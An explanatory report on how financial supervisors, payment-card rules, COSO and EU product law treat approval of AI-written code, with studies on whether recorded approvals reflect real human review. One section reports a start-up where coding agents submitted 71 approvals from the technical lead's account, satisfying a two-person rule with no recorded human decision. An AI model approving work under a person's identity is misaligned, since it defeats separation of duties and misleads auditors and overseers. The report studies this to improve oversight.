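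BaFin calls the document a "nicht verpflichtende Hilfestellung" (non-compulsory assistance) and states that it doesn't define supervisory expectations. *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, by the law firm Jones Day, predicts that supervisors will nevertheless use the document as a de facto benchmark. Its status matters little for approvals, because firms have to follow Article 17 whether or not they follow BaFin's advice.

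In its passage on coding assistants, BaFin mainly warns that generated code may call AI functions the developer doesn't know about. A program that a bank planned as ordinary software could start sending data to an outside model. BaFin suggests static analysis to find such calls, and says deeper checks of the code's quality and comprehensibility can provide extra assurance. It also recommends documenting the code properly for its testers. It doesn't ask in this passage for a record that somebody read the code.

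BaFin also notes that AI assistants let staff outside the IT department build complex applications. DORA's rules on development and testing cover this software too. An actuary who builds a pricing tool with an agent might struggle to comply if nobody else in the department can judge the code.

### APRA: more code than the controls can handle

In late 2025, Australia's prudential supervisor, APRA, examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds were using AI. In an April letter to the whole industry, APRA (2026) reported that the "volume and speed of AI assisted software development" was straining change and release controls. APRA gives no figures for this, but open-source maintainers describe a similar strain.

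APRA expects "robust security testing across AI‑generated code, software components and libraries". This is more specific than anything in BaFin's passage on coding assistants, but a firm could meet it with evidence about the code alone, such as automated scans, and have no record of a person's involvement.

APRA also expects "human involvement for high-risk decisions and accountability". This appears in a list of expectations about how firms govern AI in general, alongside staff training and an inventory of AI tools, so it isn't necessarily a demand that people approve important AI-written changes. APRA doesn't define a high-risk decision and may have been thinking mainly of decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Releasing a change to a bank's payment system could reasonably count as well, but a minor change, such as correcting a spelling mistake on its website, surely wouldn't.

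APRA also found problems that affect the quality of firms' records. Identity and access management systems had not yet adjusted to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents", and many internal audit teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where it was generating code or acting autonomously. An auditor in such a team could confirm that an approval exists but might not notice that the approver had been instructing the AI that wrote the code.

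APRA also wants firms to fix security flaws faster because attackers are using AI to find and exploit them. But more urgent fixes send more changes through controls that APRA already considers strained, and leave less time to examine each one.

The letter, which APRA describes as guidance, doesn't create a new rule on code approval. But APRA's existing prudential standards apply to AI, and it threatens stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately.

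### Britain and the United States

In October, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. They are meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* reports that the FCA reaffirmed in June that it doesn't plan AI-specific rules. It will rely on existing ones, including the regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm's business.

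BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the FCA's paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects. The senior managers regime doesn't provide that clarity for software changes, because an executive can be answerable for a bank's technology without having heard of a particular change. A firm therefore still needs some other record of who approved it.

On 17 April, three US federal banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will rely on a faulty quantitative model, such as one that estimates whether borrowers will repay. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, states that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing rapidly.

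This exclusion has little effect on software changes. The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, so it never covered most ordinary software, whether a person or an agent wrote it. If an agent writes the code for a credit-scoring model, the guidance would presumably still cover the model, because the exclusion applies to AI models and not to everything people make with them.

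The OCC states that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and that examiners won't criticise a bank for not complying. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that generative AI tools are still subject to the general expectations for managing risk at banks. In April, the agencies were planning to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

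State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State insurance supervisors have a similar aid for gathering evidence about insurers' AI, which isn't a new law or a certification scheme, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Even an optional list of questions can influence which records companies keep, because a bank or insurer that receives the questions will need records to answer them.

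### How auditors test changes

Supervisors mostly set rules for a firm's procedures, and auditors then test whether staff followed them. For software changes, an auditor typically works as follows:

1. Get a list of every change to an important system during the year, preferably from the system that released them. A list that developers compiled by hand might leave out the changes nobody approved.
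2. Pick a sample, often at random.
3. For each change, find the request, the test results, the approval and the release date.
4. Check that the approver was independent, had the authority to approve, and did so before the release.
5. Investigate any gaps, and decide whether they are isolated mistakes or signs that the procedure doesn't work.

A sample is better at testing a procedure than at finding a particular bad change. Suppose a company made 1,000 changes in a year and 50 of them lacked proper approval. A random sample of 25 would miss all 50 a little over a quarter of the time, since 0.95 to the 25th power is about 0.28. If only one change lacked approval, the auditor would have a 2.5% chance of picking it.

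Now suppose that coding agents increase the number of changes to 5,000, and 5% still lack approval. A sample of 25 is about as likely as before to include an unapproved change, but there are 250 of them instead of 50. The chance that the sample includes any particular bad change falls to 0.5%. A company could reduce this risk by having software check every change for an approval and having people investigate the exceptions.

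In its letter, APRA also criticises reliance on samples, but on the grounds that they are unsuitable for AI models whose behaviour changes over time. A software change stays the same once a company has released it, so that objection doesn't apply to approval records.

### The payment-card rule

Businesses that handle card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), generally because of their contracts with banks and card companies rather than a financial regulator's rules. Rule 6.2.3.1 of the standard, reproduced on the website WithPCI, is unusually precise about who reviews code.

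When a company reviews a change manually, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding and how to review code. Management must then review and approve the change before release. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, "management" can include someone formally responsible for controlling releases, as long as that person neither wrote nor reviewed the change. A compliant manual review therefore involves an author, a reviewer and a separate approver.

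According to WithPCI, assessors test this by examining evidence of code changes to verify that the required reviews took place. A company can't pass with a written policy alone.

But the rule begins with "If manual code reviews are performed", so it doesn't require manual reviews. Stanford University's *Custom application code change reviews policy*, which follows an older version of the standard, allows staff to carry out the activities around code changes manually or automatically. A company that relies on automated review might therefore comply with this rule without any record of a human reviewer.

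AI-written code also makes the phrase "originating code author" harder to apply. If a developer prompts an agent and then reads the result, the developer could claim to be the reviewer because the agent wrote the code. That interpretation fits the wording but leaves the change without an independent reviewer, as when Marek approved his own agent's fix. A cautious company would treat the developer as the author and have someone else review the change.

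The standard also lets companies design their own controls if they meet its stated objective, which here is a manual review process that "cannot be bypassed and is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". A company would have to show that its reviewers find flaws, which is more demanding than having the right names on a record.

### What COSO adds

In the US, companies and their auditors commonly judge controls over financial reporting against a framework from COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, published in February 2026, explains how to apply that framework to generative AI. This guidance isn't law, and Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies not to treat it as "a prescriptive rulebook".

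COSO mentions AI-written code only briefly, in an example of people working with AI: "Human programmer uses GenAI to write code, which they then review". The programmer who requests the code also reviews it. COSO uses this example to illustrate what AI can do, not as a sufficient control. It says that ordinary change management and separation of duties "remain necessary", and leaves them to existing guidance.

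Most of its new advice concerns changes to the AI system. Companies should document approvals for changes to prompts, the thresholds for letting a system act alone, and the material it retrieves information from. In one example, an agent matches accounting entries and posts them automatically when its confidence is above a set level. Any change to that level needs approval from several parties, logged evidence and a check of later results.

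This advice can also apply to coding agents. Someone who edits an agent's standing instructions so that it no longer runs security tests might affect hundreds of later code changes. A company that carefully approves each line of code but lets anyone edit those instructions would have a large gap in its controls.

COSO insists less on human checking than open-source maintainers tend to. It recommends human involvement in proportion to the risk, and accepts "independent validation steps (human or automated)" for AI-related changes. It says records should show what a company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, without requiring so much paperwork that the company loses the benefit of using AI.

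COSO's definition of reliance on AI is more useful for judging an approval. A company relies on AI when it uses AI output as part of the evidence that a financial-reporting control works. If a manager approves a change to the accounting system after reading only an AI reviewer's summary, that summary is part of the evidence, and the company should keep the prompt, configuration and model version used to produce it. If the manager examines the change and its test results directly, the company may need to keep less evidence about the AI.

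In many repositories, the approval record wouldn't show which of these the manager did. Deloitte recommends that companies agree with their auditors early about what will count as sufficient evidence. For AI-assisted approvals, that agreement could cover whether the approver must note what they examined, since an auditor can't recover that information a year later.

### A change with one record missing

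Suppose Marek's company processes card payments in the EU and gives its coding agent a separate account, billing-agent. An auditor picks 25 of the year's changes, and one of them corrects how the billing system rounds late fees.

| What the auditor looks for | What the company's records contain | Result of a quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A ticket that describes the rounding error, opened by billing-agent on 3 March | The purpose is clear |
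| Author | billing-agent | The company knows this account |
| Test | 48 functional tests, all passed on 3 March | The change worked as expected |
| Approval | Marek, 4 March, 11:30 | The approver isn't the author |
| Release | 4 March, 15:00 | The approval came first |

The change passes if the auditor compares only names and dates. But the agent opened the ticket because someone told it to look at late fees, and the company has no record of who that was.

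If Marek gave the instruction, he both requested and approved the change, which is what Article 17 is meant to prevent. If his colleague Dana gave it, Marek's approval may well be independent. The ticket, tests and approval would look identical either way. The agent's session log might show who gave the instruction, but if nobody kept it, the auditor would have to rely on Marek's and Dana's memories. The auditor would probably report a gap in the evidence even if the code is perfect.

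Under the payment-card rule, if the company counts Marek as the manual reviewer, somebody in management still has to review and approve the change, and there is no record of that. For an Australian company following APRA's letter, the problem would be that the 48 tests check whether the fees are right, not whether the new code is secure.

The company could easily fix the first gap by making the agent record in every ticket who instructed it, and by preventing that person from approving the result. This is harder when an automatic error alert starts the agent. COSO recommends that every AI tool have a named owner, so the company could treat the agent's owner as the requester and have someone else approve the agent's changes.

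## What does product law require of software that contains AI-written code?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes a company that sells software, or a device that contains it, responsible for the security of all the code, even if AI or unpaid volunteers wrote some of it. But the Act doesn't require a person to approve each change or let the company demand records from volunteers whose code it uses.

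### The seller answers for all the code

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, which it defines as a person or organisation that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A company that has a coding agent write its whole product is therefore still the manufacturer.

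From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must take these steps before it sells a product:

1. Assess the product's cybersecurity risks and take them into account, from planning through to maintenance.
2. Exercise "due diligence" on other people's components, including free open-source ones, so that they don't make the product insecure.
3. Write technical documentation that includes the risk assessment.
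4. Check the product against the Act's security requirements, declare that it meets them and add the CE mark.

Manufacturers of most products can do the final check themselves, but products such as smart door locks and baby monitors face stricter procedures. Manufacturers must keep the documentation for at least ten years and give it to a national authority that makes a reasoned request.

None of these steps requires a person to read the code, but the documentation must contain "all relevant data or details of the means used" to meet the security requirements. That presumably includes review records if a company relies on its engineers to read every AI-written change, or test results if it relies on automated tests.

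The Act requires manufacturers to let customers contact them by some means other than automated tools. It has no similar rule for writing or reviewing code.

After release, the manufacturer must decide whether each update is a "substantial modification", which counts as a new product and needs a new check. This depends on the update's effect on risk, not its size, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that adds a new interface outsiders can reach. A coding agent could add one while fixing something else, and if the company didn't notice, it might sell what is legally a new product without having checked it. Software could look for such changes, but the company would still need a way to compare each update with its risk assessment.

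Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A company may therefore have to fix AI-written code long after the developer who generated it has left, so it has a practical reason to make sure someone understands the code from the start.

### Does the Commission's guidance mention AI-written code?

Sonar's *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* concludes that the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are the same whether a person, an AI assistant or an autonomous agent wrote the code. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits when companies worry about complying, but its interpretation fits the Act. The Act defines software simply as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and its introduction describes the security requirements as technology-neutral.

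On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The guidance probably covers AI-written code only in passing, if at all. None of the section headings in the Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), mention it. Neither do law firms' summaries of the final version, including Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and a detailed account by Lewis Silkin (2026).

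In the draft, the Commission said it might later publish guidance on how the Act interacts with the EU's AI Act, and Orrick reports that this has not changed. Neither the current guidance nor any later version would be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Technical standards may have more practical effect. Once the EU recognises a standard, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the standard on secure development was due by 31 October 2026. If it includes human code review, manufacturers will have a strong reason to do it even though the Act doesn't require it.

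Manufacturers will also have to keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. The coding agent that wrote a component wouldn't appear on this list, because the agent isn't part of the product.

### Who is exempt?

People who contribute code to an open-source project are exempt if they aren't responsible for the project, whether or not they used AI. The guidance treats maintainers as responsible for a project if they publish the software and have the main say over its development and releases. But they have a manufacturer's duties only if they supply the software commercially. Orrick's summary covers several common situations.

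| Situation | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Volunteers publish a library for free | Exempt |
| They add a donation link | Usually still exempt, unless donating is in effect the price of access |
| An individual offers a free version and a paid version | A manufacturer for the paid version, exempt for the free one |
| A company offers a free version and a paid version | A manufacturer for the paid version, with lighter duties for the free one |
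| Someone offers software that users only access remotely | Usually outside the Act |

The Act is less clear about whether paid support makes software commercial. Its introduction suggests that charging more for technical support than it costs to provide might do so. According to Orrick, the guidance accepts optional support sold separately. Maintainers who earn a living from support contracts therefore rely partly on guidance that is not binding.

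Medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation products are outside the Act because they have their own EU safety rules.

### Lighter duties for foundations

Many volunteer projects depend on a foundation that runs their websites or manages their development but doesn't sell their software. The Act calls such an organisation an "open-source software steward" if it provides sustained support for software intended for commercial use and ensures that the software remains viable. An individual can't be a steward.

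Stewards need a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. They must cooperate with national authorities and show them the policy on request. If they are involved in developing the software, they must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They may not put a CE mark on the software, and they don't face administrative fines, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) by the IT company noze.

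A foundation could include rules on AI contributions in its cybersecurity policy, and an authority could then ask to see them. But the Act doesn't require such rules, and an authority that received the policy still wouldn't know whether the project's maintainers had followed it for a particular change.

It isn't always clear who counts as a steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, complains that the Commission didn't exempt organisations that give only incidental support. The OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, points out that not every project needs a steward. CPANSec, the security group for a collection of Perl software, says that no organisation there naturally fits the definition.

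### A volunteer library in a thermostat

Suppose two volunteers maintain a free library that reads data from temperature sensors. A contributor uses a coding agent to add support for a new sensor and says the tests pass. The maintainers merge the change, and in 2028 a company ships the library in an internet-connected thermostat.

| Who | What the Act requires them to show | To whom |
|---|---|---|
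| The contributor | Nothing | – |
| The two maintainers | Nothing | – |
| A foundation acting as steward, if there is one | Its cybersecurity policy | A national authority, on request |
| The company | Its technical documentation, including the risk assessment | A national authority, on request |
| The company | A declaration that the thermostat meets the requirements, security instructions and the date when support ends | Customers |

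The maintainers may still ask the contributor to disclose AI use or explain the code, but only because of their own policy.

The company is responsible for due diligence on the library. The Act's introduction suggests four kinds of check and expects manufacturers to consider one or more of them, depending on the component and its risk:

- Does the component have a CE mark?
- Does it get regular security updates?
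- Does it have any vulnerabilities listed in public databases?
- Does it pass additional security tests?

The first check doesn't help here, because the volunteers don't sell the library and it has no CE mark. A good update history suggests that the volunteers maintain the library, but not that anybody read the new code. A flaw the agent introduced last month probably won't be in a vulnerability database yet. Additional tests are therefore the most useful check for new AI-written code. For example, the company could feed the library corrupted sensor readings and see whether it crashes or lets an attacker take control.

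If the contributor disclosed AI use, the company could use that to decide where to test first. CPANSec would also like manufacturers to consider whether a project can survive in the long term. This is sensible, because a company that ships a well-reviewed library could still have no one to fix it.

### Can the company make the volunteers supply evidence?

The Act doesn't give the company any such power. The company could send the maintainers a questionnaire about how they reviewed the AI-written code, but they could legally ignore it. If they didn't reply, that wouldn't excuse a poor risk assessment by the company.

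The company would do better to review the code itself and share the results, pay the maintainers to review it and keep records under a contract, or choose another library. The contract would create obligations that the Act doesn't, but only for maintainers who agree to it.

Financial support from manufacturers doesn't by itself make a project commercial. But if manufacturers use the library and regularly help to develop it or pay for its upkeep, the Act treats the library as intended for commercial use. An organisation that provides sustained support for it might then become a steward. The two maintainers wouldn't become stewards, because they are individuals, but an association they set up to receive the money might.

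The Act also lets the Commission create voluntary security attestation programmes to assess whether open-source software meets all or some of the Act's requirements. Manufacturers could use the results in their due diligence. The developers wouldn't have to start or pay for an assessment, since a manufacturer, another user or a public body could do so. One assessment of the temperature library could then save many companies from sending the same questionnaire.

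The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, believes these programmes could reduce companies' costs and provide long-term funding for open source. The OpenSSF insists that projects' participation must stay "strictly voluntary" and must not shift legal liability to the projects. These positions are compatible in principle, but commercial pressure might make participation feel less voluntary. If most large companies preferred attested components, volunteers who declined to participate might lose users and the funding that comes with them.

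An attestation under the Act would cover the software's security and how its developers handle vulnerabilities. It could give the thermostat company good evidence that the library was safe to use, without showing whether a person had read the AI-written part.

### When attackers find a flaw

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, even in products that were already on sale. They must report to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

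Suppose the thermostat company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 10 January 2028, that attackers are using a flaw in the library to break into its thermostats. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a fix on 20 January, its final report is due by 3 February. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the time starts when the company is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw.

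The Act doesn't require these reports to identify who wrote or approved the faulty code. The final report on a severe incident must include the likely root cause or type of threat, so a company might mention careless review. But it could also describe the cause as a programming error without explaining why nobody caught it.

The company must tell the maintainers about the flaw even if nobody has exploited it, and share any fix it has developed. This could add to the volunteers' workload, because if 200 companies use the library, all of them might report the same flaw. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance reduces this risk by excusing companies from reporting if they can confirm that the maintainers already know. It also advises manufacturers to follow a project's existing process for security reports.

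A company might use AI to write a fix for a project that forbids AI-written code. The Act requires manufacturers to share "the relevant code or documentation", so the company could perhaps describe its fix and let the volunteer maintainers write their own. Either way, the company still has to fix its thermostats, and the maintainers don't have to accept its code.

Companies that break the Act's rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines give companies a strong reason to know what is in their products, but not necessarily to have people approve each change. A company might decide that more testing is a better use of its money.

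### The AI Act's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, headed "Human oversight", requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use. These systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can get credit. The article does not require people to check AI-written code.

Whether Article 14 applies depends on what the finished software does, not on how it was written. It doesn't cover an ordinary payroll program that contains no AI, even if a coding agent wrote it, but it does cover an AI system for ranking job applicants, even if a team wrote it entirely by hand. If an agent helps write the ranking system, the developers must make sure that recruiters can oversee the system's decisions, but Article 14 doesn't require them to record who approved each line of code.

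The article also requires something similar to two-person review. When a high-risk system remotely identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. These people check the system's answer and don't need to have seen its code.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For high-risk AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

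Some products will have to comply with both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets that Act's security requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, provided the manufacturer demonstrates this in its declaration. The product must still meet the AI Act's human oversight requirements in Article 14, so a thoroughly tested recruitment system could fail to comply because recruiters had no effective way to override it.

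### When human review removes the need for a label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act comes much closer to what open-source maintainers ask for, but it covers published text. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

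A newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written article about an election without a label if an editor had reviewed it and the newspaper took responsibility for it. Many software projects, by contrast, require contributors to disclose that they used AI, as well as review the code and take responsibility for it.

The difference makes some sense because readers of the article can hold the newspaper responsible without knowing how its staff wrote the text, while a maintainer who learns that a contributor used AI can use that to decide what to examine more closely before accepting the code.

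A voluntary code of practice is intended to help publishers follow Article 50. Its first draft, from December 2025, would have had publishers who relied on the exemption document:

- who held editorial responsibility
- how they had organised the human review
- when someone reviewed and approved the text
- which final version that person approved

This record would be useful for software too, especially the reference to the final version, since an approval on GitHub can sometimes remain in place after the code has changed. But a publisher could complete all four items after someone had only skimmed the article.

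Article 50(4) doesn't normally apply to source code, because code isn't text published to inform the public. It might apply to an AI-written public announcement about a dangerous flaw in widely used software. An editor's approval could then remove the need to label the announcement, but it wouldn't show that anyone had reviewed the software.

### What US agencies ask their suppliers

The Cyber Resilience Act lets buyers ask for stronger security than the law requires, so a customer could make human review a condition of a contract. The US government has used its purchasing power to influence how companies develop software. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to have each software supplier attest that it followed certain secure-development practices.

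The government published a common form for these statements in March 2024. A supplier's chief executive, or someone authorised to act for the company, had to sign it. The signer attested that the company protected the systems it used to develop and build software, made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, kept track of where its code and components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities with automated tools or comparable processes.

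The form didn't ask suppliers to state that a person had reviewed every change. The federal development framework behind it recognised both human code review and automated analysis, and let organisations decide which to use. A supplier that followed the listed practices could have signed truthfully even if AI wrote most of its code.

Open-source volunteers also didn't have to sign attestations. Agencies didn't need them for open-source software that they obtained directly and for free. When a supplier built a free library into its product, only the supplier had to sign.

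In January 2026, OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement through memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on its own risk assessment. The common form is now optional, so a supplier could receive different requests from two agencies that buy the same program.

An agency worried about AI-written code can now ask for something more specific, such as a description of how a supplier's engineers review it, or records for a sample of changes. The description would be easier to supply, but the agency would have to take the supplier's word for it. The agency could at least use the records to check whether somebody other than the author had approved each change.

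## Does a recorded approval show that someone reviewed the change?

An approval is good evidence that an account accepted a change, but weak evidence that a person read it. Many AI-written changes have no recorded human review, and people who do check AI-written code can miss serious defects while feeling confident that they haven't.

### 71 approvals at a start-up

Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers, makes software that helps credit funds assess borrowers. It is preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a service company protects its customers' data. Since 3 October 2026, no one has been able to merge a change into the company's main code until it has passed a test and been approved from an account other than its author's. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, checked the 263 merges from the next two weeks, leaving out those from a bot that updates outside libraries,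 and found that all of them met the rule.

But for 71 of the changes (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by a coding agent from the account of Adam Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of the decisions himself and left others to agents, but he kept no record of which, so nobody can now establish whether a person decided to accept any particular one of the 71. By mid-October, 43 of them had reached the live product, and Manji expects an auditor to read their approvals as ordinary ones by the technical lead.

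The two other engineers approved the remaining 192 merges, and at least one of them also relied on agents. That engineer's agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer checks their findings and decides what to post. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. An agent may have drafted these reviews, so an auditor could be wrong to take their length as a sign of care.

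A recorded approval can also omit a reviewer's conditions. An engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged the changes without the fix.

Manji studied his own very small company, so we can't tell from his figures how common such approvals are elsewhere. But any team that lets agents use people's accounts could produce the same kind of record.

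### How often do people review agents' changes?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, are shares of all pull requests in each group.

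| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, projects with both | People's pull requests, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one review by a person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed almost the same share of each. Much of the difference between the first two columns therefore seems to come from differences between projects, which makes the 61.4% figure less alarming.

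In the projects with pull requests from both agents and people, though, about 26% of human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Many of the remaining comments, such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), don't show careful reading. But a developer who reads an agent's work closely and merges it without comment leaves no review to count.

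The time a pull request takes to merge is just as hard to interpret. In the dataset of agents' pull requests used in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening, rising to 80% among those without a review or comment. Those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Six minutes is enough to read a small fix, and the person directing the agent may have read it before the pull request was opened. Some of the merges were automatic, but the records don't show which.

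*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. The paper interprets the extra comments as a sign that reviewers engage more actively with agents' work. This is doubtful, because the extra comments may just come from AI reviewers. In Duma and colleagues' comparison, AI wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests, against 56% on people's.

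A light review isn't necessarily a mistake. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that developers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, possibly because they gave Codex simpler tasks. Human review varied a lot between agents. Copilot's pull requests drew the most reviews from people, while Claude Code's waited longest for one, with a median of 12.6 hours. These agents are now well over a year out of date, so the figures describe habits that developers formed with weaker tools.

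### What do people catch when they check?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code that passed the supplied tests but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

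In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with hidden defects and traced how far participants got in each.

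| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Hidden defect present | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 (39%). Nearly all participants had done something that would look like review in a log. In five cases, they had the evidence in front of them but didn't recognise what it meant.

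In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most would probably have signed a statement of review in good faith if asked. After seeing their earlier results, participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second half of the experiment, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted.

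Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, so the 39% isn't a general catch rate. They were also supervising their own agent in a low-stakes exercise, which is closer to a contributor's check than to a maintainer's review. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects and self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57%, so experienced maintainers might do even better.

How strongly an approval indicates that code is sound depends on the share of defects reviewers catch, even when they are diligent. Suppose 20% of the changes sent to a project contain a serious defect, and reviewers approve every change in which they find nothing wrong and reject the rest.

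| Share of defects that reviewers catch | Share of approved changes that are still defective |
|---|---|
| 0% (nobody reads the changes) | 20% |
| 8% | 19% |
| 39% | 13% |
| 75% | 6% |

If reviewers catch 39% of defective changes, they would approve 12 defective changes and 80 good ones out of every 100, so 13% of the approved changes would be defective. An approval from a careful reviewer with a low catch rate is therefore only slightly better evidence that a change is good than an approval from someone who never looked at it.

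### Do labels make reviewers more careful?

Many projects require contributors to disclose AI use partly so that reviewers can look harder. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at a passage when it had the label, up to 60% longer for complex code. But their eyes moved across it in much the same way with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness. They didn't measure how many of the faults planted in the code participants caught, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

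The labels included an invented prompt, which 14 of the 32 participants used as background or as a requirement to check the code against. This supports some projects' practice of asking contributors for their prompts.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with random labels for the author's rank and AI use. They rated the code about the same whether or not the author had supposedly used AI, but slightly higher when the author was supposedly a principal engineer than when the author was supposedly at the most junior level. An approval may therefore partly reflect the author's job title.

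The AI label was only a line in the commit message, and some engineers may not have noticed it. Almost all of them also used AI to write code, so people in a project that is hostile to AI might react differently. The result gives contributors at companies like Microsoft some reassurance that disclosing AI use won't count against them.

### Automation bias and overload

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A maintainer commits an error of commission by approving a faulty change because an AI reviewer marked it ready. If the maintainer checks only the lines the AI reviewer commented on and misses a flaw elsewhere, that is an error of omission.

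Most experiments on this have studied people writing code with AI, not reviewing it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises several. In one, 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT that researchers had rigged to recommend MD5, an insecure method, and warnings didn't overcome their reliance on ChatGPT. In another, with 47 participants, people with AI help wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. A third, with 58 participants, found only marginal differences on a single task, so the effect probably varies a lot between tasks.

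There is less evidence from code review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time, because the AI's comments redirected their attention. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a developer worried that reviewers would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". This describes an error of omission, but it comes from only one survey response.

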